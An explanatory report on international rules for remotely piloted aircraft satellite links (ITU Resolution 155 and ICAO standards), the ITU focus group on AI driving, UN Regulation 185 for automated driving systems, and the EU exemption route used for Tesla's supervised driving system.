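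Commercial communications satellites had plenty of capacity, but the ITU classes them in the fixed-satellite service, which is meant mainly for links between antennas at fixed points on the ground. Governments had used these satellites for years to fly their own drones in airspace closed to other traffic. The 2012 conference tried to extend the practice to civil aircraft flying among other traffic. According to ICAO's *Review of the Report on the Results of the International Telecommunication Union* (2024), the attempt failed because delegates could not agree on how to run a safety link in a service that has no safety priority.

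### The compromise of 2015

In 2015 governments agreed on Resolution 155, which opened two pairs of commercial bands to civil remotely piloted aircraft. In the Ku band, signals go up to the satellite at about 14 gigahertz (GHz) and come down at 11 to 12.75 GHz. In the Ka band, they go up at about 30 GHz and come down at about 20 GHz. Only geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, could carry these signals. ICAO had not considered a lower commercial band because an aircraft cannot carry a large enough antenna for it.

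The permission came with conditions, which ITU's *Resolution 155 (Rev.WRC-19)* (2019) sets out in the version that followed a light revision:

- Nobody may use the bands for control links before ICAO has adopted the "relevant" standards.
- The aircraft's antenna has no more protection than an ordinary ground antenna on the same satellite network, and the aircraft must tolerate interference from lawful transmitters on the ground.
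- The links must not constrain other satellite networks when governments negotiate over frequencies.
- Satellite companies and drone operators must monitor interference in real time, predict it and plan for it.
- The responsible governments must act immediately on harmful interference, since freedom from it is "imperative" for safety.

These conditions are in tension, because the aircraft must accept interference while governments must keep its link free of harmful interference. The radio rules don't give the link priority, so the compromise works only if aviation rules make up for that. The operator has to show that the flight stays safe when the signal degrades, and the aviation regulator has to check this.

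Satellite companies, radio regulators and aviation authorities all objected to the arrangement, for different reasons. According to ICAO, some radio regulators thought that governments had failed to give a safety link the priority it deserved. Some satellite companies feared that a company whose network carried safety traffic might gain an advantage in negotiations with its rivals, so they wanted the resolution to rule out any special status. Some aviation regulators and companies thought a link without priority might be an unacceptable risk, and worried that the precedent could weaken the protection of aviation's other frequencies.

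Iran raised a more technical objection in its *Working Document towards Preliminary Draft Revision of Resolution 155 (Rev.WRC-19)* (2020). Aircraft already used near-identical antennas and satellites for services that no lives depended on, such as passenger internet. Governments had struggled to agree on protecting ground users from those antennas. Iran argued that, for drones, the ITU had not studied the reverse problem of how existing users of the bands would affect the control link. Its draft also made clear that meeting the resolution's conditions would not oblige any government to license the links in its own airspace.

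### How each body came to wait for the other

The condition about ICAO standards tied two slow procedures together:

1. **2015.** The conference barred use of the bands until ICAO had adopted its standards, without assuming that ICAO would be able to write them. ICAO's expert panel, set up the year before, was aiming for 2022.
2. **2019.** The next conference met before ICAO had adopted any link standards. Governments made only slight changes to the resolution, ordered more study and scheduled a review for 2023.
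3. **2021.** ICAO adopted its general link standards, without the chapters on particular satellite systems.
4. **2023.** Governments reviewed the resolution with ICAO's standards still incomplete, and suspended it.

Novella shows that ICAO's target slipped from 2022 to 2024, 2026 and then 2028 "at the best". Satellite companies could do little in the meantime. Governments claim frequencies for satellite networks by sending filings to the ITU, but under the 2019 text its radio bureau could not process filings for drone links until governments had carried out nearly all the resolution's other provisions. One of these was the 2023 review, so no company could have had such a filing processed before then, even if ICAO had finished early.

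The engineers had a similar problem. ITU and ICAO experts were both working out the technical characteristics of the links, which the ITU needed for its interference studies and ICAO for its standards. ICAO presented 2,880 sample calculations of whether a signal would get through by commercial satellite. In the calculations, the signal got through in every Ka-band case and in between two thirds and four fifths of the Ku-band cases. Signals were typically 10 to 15 decibels above the minimum, or roughly 10 to 30 times the minimum power. Whether that margin was enough to allow for rain and interference depended on the performance that a safe flight requires, which ICAO had not yet set.

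At the 2023 conference in Dubai, ICAO wanted governments to keep the resolution but amend it. Thirteen European countries, including France, Germany and Italy, proposed a revised text (ITU, 2023). The APT, the telecommunications organisation for the Asia-Pacific region, had no common position. Most states and some aviation companies wanted to delete the resolution. ICAO thought deleting it would leave each country to make its own rules for satellite control.

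Delegates reached a compromise in the final days. On 12 December 2023 they agreed to suspend "any further action" on the resolution until a later conference decides otherwise, according to the ITU's *Minutes of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (2024). They also ordered a study, "as a matter of urgency", of satellite frequencies within aviation's own safety service, so that governments can choose a course of action for the 2031 conference. The decision is in the minutes of a half-hour meeting, not in the treaty text the conference adopted. The ITU later had to bring decisions of this kind to governments' attention in a circular, *WRC-23 decisions included in the Minutes of Plenary meetings* (2024).

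ICAO's delay only partly explains the suspension. The objections about priority and interference would have remained even if every standard had been ready. But the missing standards made those objections harder to answer, because the compromise relied on aviation rules for safety, and ICAO could show governments only part of those rules.

ICAO is now waiting for the ITU, whose next conference will meet in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027. According to ICAO (2026), the agenda has no item for new aviation safety frequencies, and ICAO hopes to use the conference to get the subject onto the 2031 agenda. In October 2025 Novella reported that nobody had yet contributed to the "urgent" study. European radio regulators were considering their own proposal for 2031, which would make it easier to coordinate safety satellites between 5,000 and 5,091 MHz. If governments settle the matter in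 2031, it will have taken them 24 years.

### What an operator needs from each body

Suppose a Portuguese company wants to fly a cargo aircraft over Morocco from a pilot station in Lisbon. It uses a satellite network that Luxembourg has registered with the ITU, and the signal goes up from an antenna in Italy. The table combines ICAO's draft operator rules, as given in the ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023), with ICAO's reading of how Resolution 155 divides duties.

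| State | Aviation rules | Radio rules |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal (aircraft and operator) | Certifies the aircraft together with its station and link; approves the operator's contract with the link company | Licenses the transmitter on the aircraft |
| Luxembourg (satellite network and link company) | Authorises the link company | Agrees the network's frequencies with other states; deals with interference from its satellite |
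| Italy (ground antenna) | None | Licenses the antenna and notifies the ITU |
| Morocco (overflown) | Grants or refuses the special authorisation under Article 8 | Agrees to the use of the link over its territory; reports interference |

With only the ITU's permission, this company would have a frequency but no certified link and no agreed procedure for when the link is lost. ICAO's standards alone would let Portugal certify the aircraft, but the company would have no internationally agreed right to use the commercial bands it planned on. Until governments decide whether drones may use those bands, the company can legally use only ground stations along the route or the limited capacity of satellites that already serve aviation safety. Most of ICAO's link standards apply to any frequency, so they will still be useful if governments choose a different band in 2031.

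### An examination for AI drivers

The ITU's standardisation arm set up its Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving in 2019. Focus groups are open to outsiders and do preparatory work for a permanent study group, in this case Study Group 16, which covered multimedia. Focus groups cannot adopt even the ITU's voluntary standards, called Recommendations.

The group wanted countries to agree on a "universal minimal performance threshold" for AI that drives, according to ITU's *FG-AI4AD*, a plan the group presented at a workshop in January 2020. The benchmark was a competent and careful human driver. The group also expected its work to lead to Recommendations on how to judge the software's behaviour, including on public roads after sale. Human drivers normally keep their licence after passing one test, but the group had in mind something closer to continual assessment, using evidence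 from the car's own systems.

Its case rested on public trust. Road crashes kill about 1.3 million people a year and are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29, according to ITU's *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD)*. AI might reduce these deaths, but the group thought people would accept it only if it drove at least as well as a good human driver.

To find out what the public expected, the group ran a survey on what it called the Molly problem. A girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her, and there are no witnesses. The group asked whether the software should detect that the car has hit someone, stop, and call for help, and whether it should later be able to show when it detected Molly, when it recognised her as a person, and what it did to avoid her. The survey also covered near misses.

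The better-known trolley problem is about whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. The Molly problem is more useful to a regulator because it leads to requirements that engineers can build and inspectors can check. For example, a crash recorder that starts only after a heavy impact might store nothing when a car hits a child. But a public consultation shows only what its respondents want. It cannot determine how often an AI driver may be allowed to make a mistake, which a performance threshold would have to specify.

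The group ended its work on 29 September 2022 and passed three reports to Study Group 16. The first proposes a safety data protocol, with common names for the data that authorities could use to monitor automated vehicles in service. Without common names, two manufacturers might record the same near miss in ways that a regulator could not compare. The second covers the ethical and legal side of continual monitoring. The third describes three projects to check automated vehicles against the results of the Molly consultation, at sites that already monitor such vehicles. The group had set out to define a pass mark, but its reports mainly cover the evidence needed to assess the vehicles.

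### How the vehicle regulators responded

WP.29 was the body with power over car rules, and its working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, heard from the group twice. In September 2020, ITU (2020) presented the Molly problem and suggested that vehicles' data recorders should store more information. It also gave its view of how WP.29 and the UN forum for the road traffic conventions split responsibility.

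GRVA's vice-chair replied that the ITU needed to clarify what it meant by AI and which safety problems it had in mind. GRVA already had one informal group writing safety requirements for automated vehicles and another developing ways to test them, and both invited the ITU to join. Canada's representative warned against duplicating work and wanted a formal mechanism for the ITU's participation. GRVA then agreed to ask WP.29's steering committee how the forum should treat AI.

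An expert from the ITU gave the second presentation at GRVA's fifteenth session in January 2023, after the focus group had closed. It covered the data protocol and the three monitoring projects. GRVA's minutes describe the presentation but record no decision to use the protocol or the projects. WP.29 wrote its 2026 rules for automated driving through its own groups.

The reports made little visible progress inside the ITU either. According to the ITU's web page on the focus group, they were transferred to Study Group 16 "for further deliberation". The page lists no Recommendation based on them. In late 2024 governments merged Study Group 16 into a new group, Study Group 21. The ITU's current work on AI standards covers much more than driving.

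### Why governments followed one plan and not the other

One explanation for the difference is that a government that ignores the frequency plan can harm its own services, since two neighbours that put different services on the same frequency may both lose their signals. A country that sets its own standard for AI drivers suffers no comparable harm when its neighbour chooses another. The ITU also has a treaty mandate over radio frequencies but none over vehicle safety.

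The ITU's mandate explains much of the difference between the two cases. ICAO needed the ITU to give drones a frequency, but WP.29 could write rules for automated cars without it. GRVA's members asked about definitions, overlap and the proper channel, as officials tend to do when another organisation enters their field, but they did not argue that the Molly problem was a bad idea. The comparison is imperfect because a focus group cannot bind anyone, even on a subject the ITU controls. A mandate does not guarantee results either, as the unfinished satellite links show.

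The argument from self-interest is weaker, because it works only when interference hurts both sides. An army that jams satellite navigation near a front line deprives its enemy of the signal and may have other ways to navigate, but nearby airliners lose the signal too. After several years of increasing jamming and false signals, the 2023 conference adopted a resolution urging governments to prevent unauthorised transmitters from disrupting satellite navigation. The resolution also preserves governments' right to deny access to satellite navigation "for security or defence purposes". ICAO wants the 2027 conference to remove that wording.

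Governments have also broken the frequency plan in ways that harm only other countries. In 2024 the Radio Regulations Board, the elected panel that considers such complaints, asked Russia to stop interference with several European countries' satellites. The Board can investigate and publish its conclusions, but it cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter.

According to Watson, in *New research notes added to WRC-27 dossier*, one of the most contentious items for 2027 is how to limit unauthorised ground terminals for low-orbit satellite internet networks such as Starlink. Iran complained to the Board that people were using Starlink terminals there without its permission. In 2023 the Board supported Iran and called on the governments that had registered the satellites to act, but people in Iran kept using the terminals. This did little harm to the network's owner or the countries that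 had registered it, because the terminals did not disrupt their own communications.

Governments also disagree about how to pay for the system. The ITU reported that a working group of its Council had failed to agree by January 2026 on how to recover the cost of processing satellite filings. This is weak evidence about compliance, because governments can disagree about costs and still respect the register of frequencies.

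Jamming could eventually affect the one band that governments have already given to drones, which they opened in 2012. The provisional agenda for 2031 includes possible frequencies for satellite navigation between 5,030 and 5,250 MHz, a range that covers the whole drone band. ICAO opposes sharing the band because anyone trying to jam the navigation signal there could also cut a pilot's link to the aircraft.

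## Driverless cars: the UN rules of 2026

WP.29 approved the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Two years earlier, the United Nations had forecast that they could be ready by mid-2026, according to The Star's *UN* (2024). WP.29 met that date, while the IMO and ICAO missed theirs by years.

The rules cover automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. They don't cover driver assistance, in which a person must watch the road throughout. Level 3 systems still need a "fallback user", a person in the driver's seat who may look away from the road but must take over when the car alerts them. Level 4 cars need no fallback user as long as they stay within set conditions. Level 4 robotaxis already carry passengers in China and the United States, where private fleets more than doubled in 2025 to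 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in an AFP report on CTV News.

### From traffic jams to city streets

WP.29 began with a much easier case. In June 2020 it adopted UN Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver could stop watching the road but had to stay in the seat, ready to take over. The system could run only at up to 60 km/h on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams. A system that lets the driver look away belongs at Level 3, although Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) groups the regulation with driver assistance.

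Germany's vehicle authority gave Mercedes-Benz the first approval in December 2021. By then WP.29 had extended the regulation to lorries and buses. In June 2022 it raised the top speed to 130 km/h and allowed the software to change lanes.

Regulation 157 contains numerical pass marks. For example, when a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a crash if

time to collision > (difference in speed ÷ 12 m/s²) + 0.35 s

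The 12 is twice a braking rate of 6 m/s², which is hard enough to count as an emergency manoeuvre under the regulation, and the 0.35 seconds is time for the system to react. If the automated car is 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) faster than the other car, the threshold is about 1.04 seconds, a gap of just under nine metres. With a larger gap, the system fails if it crashes, provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A crash at a smaller gap may count as unavoidable under the regulation.

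Formulas like this suit a motorway, where few kinds of situations arise. For city streets, regulators would have needed separate formulas for cyclists, dogs, police officers waving traffic through a red light, and so on. WP.29 therefore developed a method based on judging the manufacturer's evidence as a whole, and set it out in guidelines in 2024. In July of that year, its drafting group began turning the guidelines into legal text, according to a working paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024).

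GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, approved both drafts in January 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that two years of intensive drafting followed a decade of groundwork.

Some of the text was still unsettled in May, when the experts restored material that the drafting group had agreed on but left out. They also considered a proposal from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how AI affects animals, to count animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question until after the vote.

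### Two votes and two dates

Governments voted twice on 24 June, once under each of WP.29's treaties. More than half of the 1958 Agreement's 62 parties voted on its version, UN Regulation 185, and all of them voted in favour, according to CTV News. The EU's 27 votes probably made up most of the total. Thirteen parties to the 1998 Agreement voted for its version, Global Technical Regulation 26. They included the United States, China and Canada, none of which belongs to the 1958 Agreement.

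The technical requirements are nearly the same in both texts. Regulation 185 adds a procedure for granting approvals and covers some light four-wheeled vehicles. Shortly before the vote, drafters changed "approval authority" to "assessment authority" in one provision of the global version, presumably because a country that relies on self-certification has no authority that approves cars.

The two texts also explain why reports disagreed about when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to do so in about a month, while GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, told AFP it would be January 2027. Guichard's date applies to Regulation 185. Unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object, the regulation will count as adopted when the six-month objection period ends in late January 2027, and according to the United Nations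 notice it enters into force the same day. That many objections are unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The one-month estimate can therefore only apply to the Global Technical Regulation, although UN News did not say so. Governments had already established that regulation by vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), so little more than registration and publication remained. The date makes no difference to manufacturers, because the regulation does not bind them until a government writes it into national law.

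### What a manufacturer has to show

Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of documented processes for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last car leaves the road. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check the system periodically, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft regulation by the law firm Sidley.

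According to draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the approving authority or a laboratory working for it should use such an audit to check that the company's safety policy recognises the risks of automated driving, sets out who is responsible for what and explains how managers involve staff in safety. The people who make safety decisions need suitable qualifications and experience. These checks do not show that the car drives well, but a company is unlikely to stop a launch in time if it cannot say who has the authority to do so.

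The manufacturer then defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive. It works like the operational envelope of a crewless ship and covers places, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. A system approved for dry motorways in daylight must recognise rain or dusk, then hand over to the fallback user or bring the car to a safe stop.

Evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Simulation is the only practical way to test millions of variations, but a simulator that models wet brakes incorrectly will give unreliable results in every test that involves them. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulation tools are credible. A late change, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to document the scope and limits of each set of tools. The authority judges whether the test environments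 were suitable, and it can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

All of this goes into the safety case. The manufacturer claims that the system is free from unreasonable risk, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. The smaller claims might be that the system detects pedestrians at night or can handle a failed camera. Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" because the authority's decision depends mainly on whether the argument holds.

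The car must also carry a data recorder. The global version of the rules requires it to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators must be able to read the data through an interface that follows a published standard, and the manufacturer must explain how to interpret the data. These requirements partly address the ITU focus group's question of whether a car's records could later show that it had detected a child.

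The manufacturer monitors its cars after sale. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, the draft requires the manufacturer to notify the authorities promptly of critical events, send a fuller report on critical and significant events soon afterwards, and report periodically on trends. The manufacturer uses what it learns to update its list of hazards.

Regulators would like warnings before anyone is hurt. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested possible warning signs on human driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Automated cars may crash for different reasons than human drivers do, so these measures still need testing on them.

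### Why there are few pass marks

Regulation 185 requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The 2020 regulation's numbers were based on the same idea, but Regulation 185 leaves the measurement to the manufacturer. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* uses this driver as a general point of comparison. A manufacturer can build a reference driver, a model with a set reaction time and braking force, and show that its software does better. It can also describe how a careful driver behaves and show that its software does the same. The guidance does not rank one method above the other, and a manufacturer can use both if it explains its choice and allows for national differences.

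The guidance also calls for care in choosing data on human drivers. Ordinary crash statistics include crashes caused by drunk and distracted drivers, so a system that beat the average could still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass-or-fail criteria. One reason is that a fixed list of tests covers only the situations on it, and engineers can tune software to pass those. Another is that nobody can measure the most important outcome directly before approval. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. If a system were exactly as dangerous as one death per 100 million miles, its chance of driving *N* miles without a death would be

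e^(−*N* ÷ 100 million)

A manufacturer would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death to be 95% confident that its system was no deadlier than human drivers, and a major software update might make the earlier miles poor evidence.

The approach also made agreement easier because countries with type approval and countries with self-certification could accept the same kind of evidence while having different people check it.

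The regulation contains firm requirements. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. But Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance limits. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, a German trade report, called the demands on driving skill modest.

### One pedestrian, from design to accident report

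Suppose a company wants the German authority to approve a driverless taxi for use in cities, including at night and in rain. Its engineers list the hazards, one of which is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. In the simulator, the taxi is travelling at 40 km/h on a wet road and the pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead.

A car's stopping distance is its speed times the reaction time, plus its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. The results below assume braking at 4 m/s², a cautious figure for a wet road, and use illustrative reaction times.

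| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Distance to stop | Result at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 km/h | 0.5 s | 21 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h |
| Human who keeps going at the same speed | 40 km/h | 1.2 s | 29 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h |
| Human who slows down beside the van | 30 km/h | 1.2 s | 19 m | Stops with about a metre to spare |

The software is much safer than a reference driver who holds 40 km/h, but it fails when compared with a driver who expects someone to step out. The draft guidance permits both comparisons, so the company could argue that its taxi is good enough, and the German officials would have to decide whether they agreed. If they did not, the company could program the taxi to slow to 30 km/h beside parked vans in the rain, which would let it stop in about 13 metres.

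The company next varies the scene in simulation, with children, darker clothes, worse tyres and different gaps between the vans. It documents that the simulator models braking on wet roads well but spray in front of the cameras badly, so it tests spray on a track, with a dummy on a moving platform. If the braking distances on the track match the simulator's, the company can put more trust in the thousands of other simulated runs. Road trials are unlikely to produce this exact event, but they can show that the taxi slows beside vans without holding up traffic too much.

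In May 2026 SAE, an engineers' association, proposed that manufacturers should analyse the root cause of any collision a driverless taxi has during trials. If the manufacturer's system played a part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

The safety case then has a claim about hidden pedestrians, an argument for why slowing down is enough, and the test results. The officials read it, audit the company and may order a track test with a variation they choose. If they are satisfied, Germany grants the approval. Austria must accept the approval if it also applies the regulation.

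A year later one of the taxis knocks over a woman carrying a large umbrella in Vienna. The recorder has kept the images. The company notifies the authorities, investigates, and finds that the software classified the umbrella as a windblown object and that the company's simulator had never included one. The company adds umbrellas to the simulation, updates the software, revises the safety case and checks its other data for similar near misses. Under the global version the same steps could apply in the United States, but American law would not require an official to read the safety case before the taxis went into service.

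### Changing the older rules

A car without a steering wheel could not have passed many older UN Regulations, however well it drove, because they were written for cars with drivers. Expert groups went through the regulations one by one and by June 2026 had submitted 92 amendments to 88 of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The list that the Council of the EU prepared for the vote includes the regulations on braking, steering and mirrors.

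This work nearly missed the deadline. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), France's representative, speaking for the expert groups, warned of delays in November 2025 and offered to split the amendments between the June and November 2026 sessions. Governments instead adopted all 92 amendments together with Regulation 185. The IMO had preferred a single new code to amending its old treaties, but WP.29 wrote a new regulation and also amended its existing ones, which its simpler amendment procedure made practical.

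The groups are still working on crash protection and electromagnetic interference, and they think urban shuttles and delivery robots may eventually need their own categories. In October 2026, Japan proposed that a lamp at the front and rear should show when software is driving. In surveys in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents wanted some way to tell this from outside the vehicle.

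### What governments have to do next

Parties to the 1958 Agreement can choose whether to apply Regulation 185. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to write it into its approval law soon. This would be a fairly small change, because the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already requires a safety management system and proof that the car is free of unreasonable risk, according to EUR-Lex.

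In January, Switzerland asked whether Regulation 185's competence requirement for approving authorities also applied to an authority that merely receives another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A country can therefore admit driverless cars without having anyone able to judge a safety case, and it then depends on the skill of foreign officials.

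China, Canada and the United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation but only have to consider adopting it, and their approaches have been very different.

**China** moved fastest, publishing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, five weeks after the vote. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries, and applies to new models from 1 July 2027 and all models a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China had prepared it while helping to lead work on the UN text, as a vice-chair of GRVA and a co-chair of the drafting group.

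The Chinese standard is stricter in form than the UN text. Officials at the industry ministry told Beijing Daily that it covers all the core technical content of the UN text, adds more detailed requirements for each level and for training users, and includes a common set of standard test scenarios (*中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批*, 2026). So China has kept the safety-case approach of the UN rules but restored some of the fixed testing that the UN drafters mostly avoided. A foreign manufacturer with a German approval will have to meet the Chinese standard separately, because the 1998 Agreement has no mutual recognition.

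**Canada**'s federal transport department, Transport Canada, consulted the public on the draft UN rules from March to May 2026. It asked, among other things, whether the draft missed risks posed by the country's winter highways and rural roads. Vorano (2026), in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*, expects Canada to write a domestic safety standard within the next few years. Canada must begin that process, but the treaty sets no deadline for finishing it.

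**The United States** has so far chosen voluntary guidance. Before the vote, the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from its vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave the public 30 days to comment on the UN draft. On 31 July, the day after China published its standard, NHTSA opened a consultation, running until at least 31 July 2027, on updating its guidance for automated driving. The proposed chapters include safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and dealings with emergency services. The guidance could therefore cover much of the same subject matter as the UN text, but companies would not have to follow it.

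American law makes a binding version of the UN rules difficult. Sidley explains that federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective so that manufacturers can certify their own cars against them. A requirement that a car be as safe as a careful driver, with the method of proof left open, does not easily meet that standard. Sidley thought the United States would "almost certainly" not copy the UN text into its regulations. Congress could change the law, and the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. American companies may follow the UN text anyway if they want to sell abroad.

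### Criticism, and the drafters' reply

In its comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports accepted much of the draft but doubted that its central requirement could be enforced. The requirement compares a system with a hypothetical driver, and Consumer Reports thought a regulator would need objective criteria to tell whether a company had met it. It also feared that, under self-certification, a safety case would become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decided that its system was safe enough, so it wanted NHTSA or independent experts to examine each one. It asked for reports to include the miles driven, since a crash count alone is a poor measure of risk. In a survey it ran in December 2024, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones.

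The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology". In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, argued that the real test would be experience on the road. He was most concerned about the people in the car. A self-driving car may still confuse an ordinary owner, and he did not want the user to become responsible while the software was driving.

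Some of the governments that wrote the rules share this concern. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed corrections to the rules for handing control from the software to a person. They pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They also want the car to keep safe control until the handover is complete, and to stop any film the user is watching as soon as the handover starts.

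The United Kingdom found drafting faults in Regulation 185. Some requirements have no instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions don't relate to any requirement. Two authorities could fill these gaps differently, but each must accept the other's approvals.

Japan raised a harder problem about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the car's path. Engineers can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause after an accident. The safety case depends on being able to explain these decisions and failures. In the Vienna example, an end-to-end model might leave no trace of the mistake about the umbrella, and the company would know only that the taxi had failed to stop. Japan has proposed identifying the issues first and then deciding whether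 these systems need their own requirements.

Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, told AFP that bringing in all the major car markets had not weakened the requirements: "This regulation is not a compromise on safety." The text partly supports him, because the United States and the EU accepted the same technical demands, including audits, recorders and reporting after sale, which a weak agreement would not have needed. But he does not answer Consumer Reports' objection about who checks the evidence and against what measure. The drafters left those points to each country and each manufacturer. Nobody will know how strict the benchmark is until authorities have accepted some safety cases and rejected others.

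Those authorities will start before their guidance document is finished. GRVA is still working on it, and WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 should enter into force. Some governments had wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A new workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026, lets countries under both treaties compare how they interpret the rules. The drafting group also has a mandate to amend both texts in at least two rounds, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

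## One country's approval and other countries' roads: Tesla in Europe

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that steers, brakes and overtakes by itself, in cities and on motorways, while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Other European countries then had to decide whether to rely on the Dutch tests, and about a dozen have chosen to. As of 5 December 2026, the EU's member states had not voted on extending the approval to the whole union, but they may do so on 15 December.

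The system is driver assistance, not an automated driving system (ADS), so UN Regulation 185 does not cover it. The driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for what the car does. In autumn 2026, Tesla changed the system's European name from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving.

### Why the system needed an exemption

WP.29 has a separate regulation for cars that steer and control their speed while a driver supervises, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which entered into force in September 2024. The original version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go, the car must warn them within five seconds, or within ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. If they look away, the car must warn them within five seconds and give a stronger warning three seconds later. If they still do not respond, it must begin to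 stop itself within another ten seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers 250 metres in those 18 seconds.

The drafters expected drivers to trust a better system more and supervise it less. They also barred manufacturers from letting drivers set a default margin by which the car exceeds the speed limit.

WP.29's working party GRVA has since proposed looser rules. It sent an amendment on hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres to a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative feared the amendment would bring driver assistance too close to an automated driving system.

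Tesla's system broke the existing rules in several ways. It let drivers keep their hands off the wheel outside motorways and set the car to go up to 50% above the detected speed limit. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, the system also needed exemptions because it works as a single end-to-end system, while current law assumes separate functions.

The EU has a procedure for such cases in Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018):

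1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority. It explains which rules the technology conflicts with and presents tests showing that the car is at least as safe as those rules would make it.
2. The authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It sends the file to the European Commission and the other member states.
3. Other countries may accept the provisional approval on their own territory, but they have no duty to.
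4. The Commission proposes a decision, and the member states vote on it in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
5. If the Commission authorises the approval, it is valid across the EU for at least three years, possibly with a cap on the number of cars. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

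Tesla was not the first company to use this route. Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways, according to RDW.

If the vote is in favour, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the rules to the new technology and, where the exemption concerns a UN Regulation, to propose an amendment at WP.29. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the same technology.

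### From the Dutch approval to the December meeting

RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, with more than 1,000 test runs in heavy city traffic, extreme weather and other conditions. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven by test cars in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. It granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on.

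Lithuania was the first country to accept the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark accepted it on 10 June, and Slovenia had done so by September. That month, Popa wrote in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) that these five countries had accepted the certificate without doing any tests of their own. Italy, the largest country to accept it, did so in the autumn.

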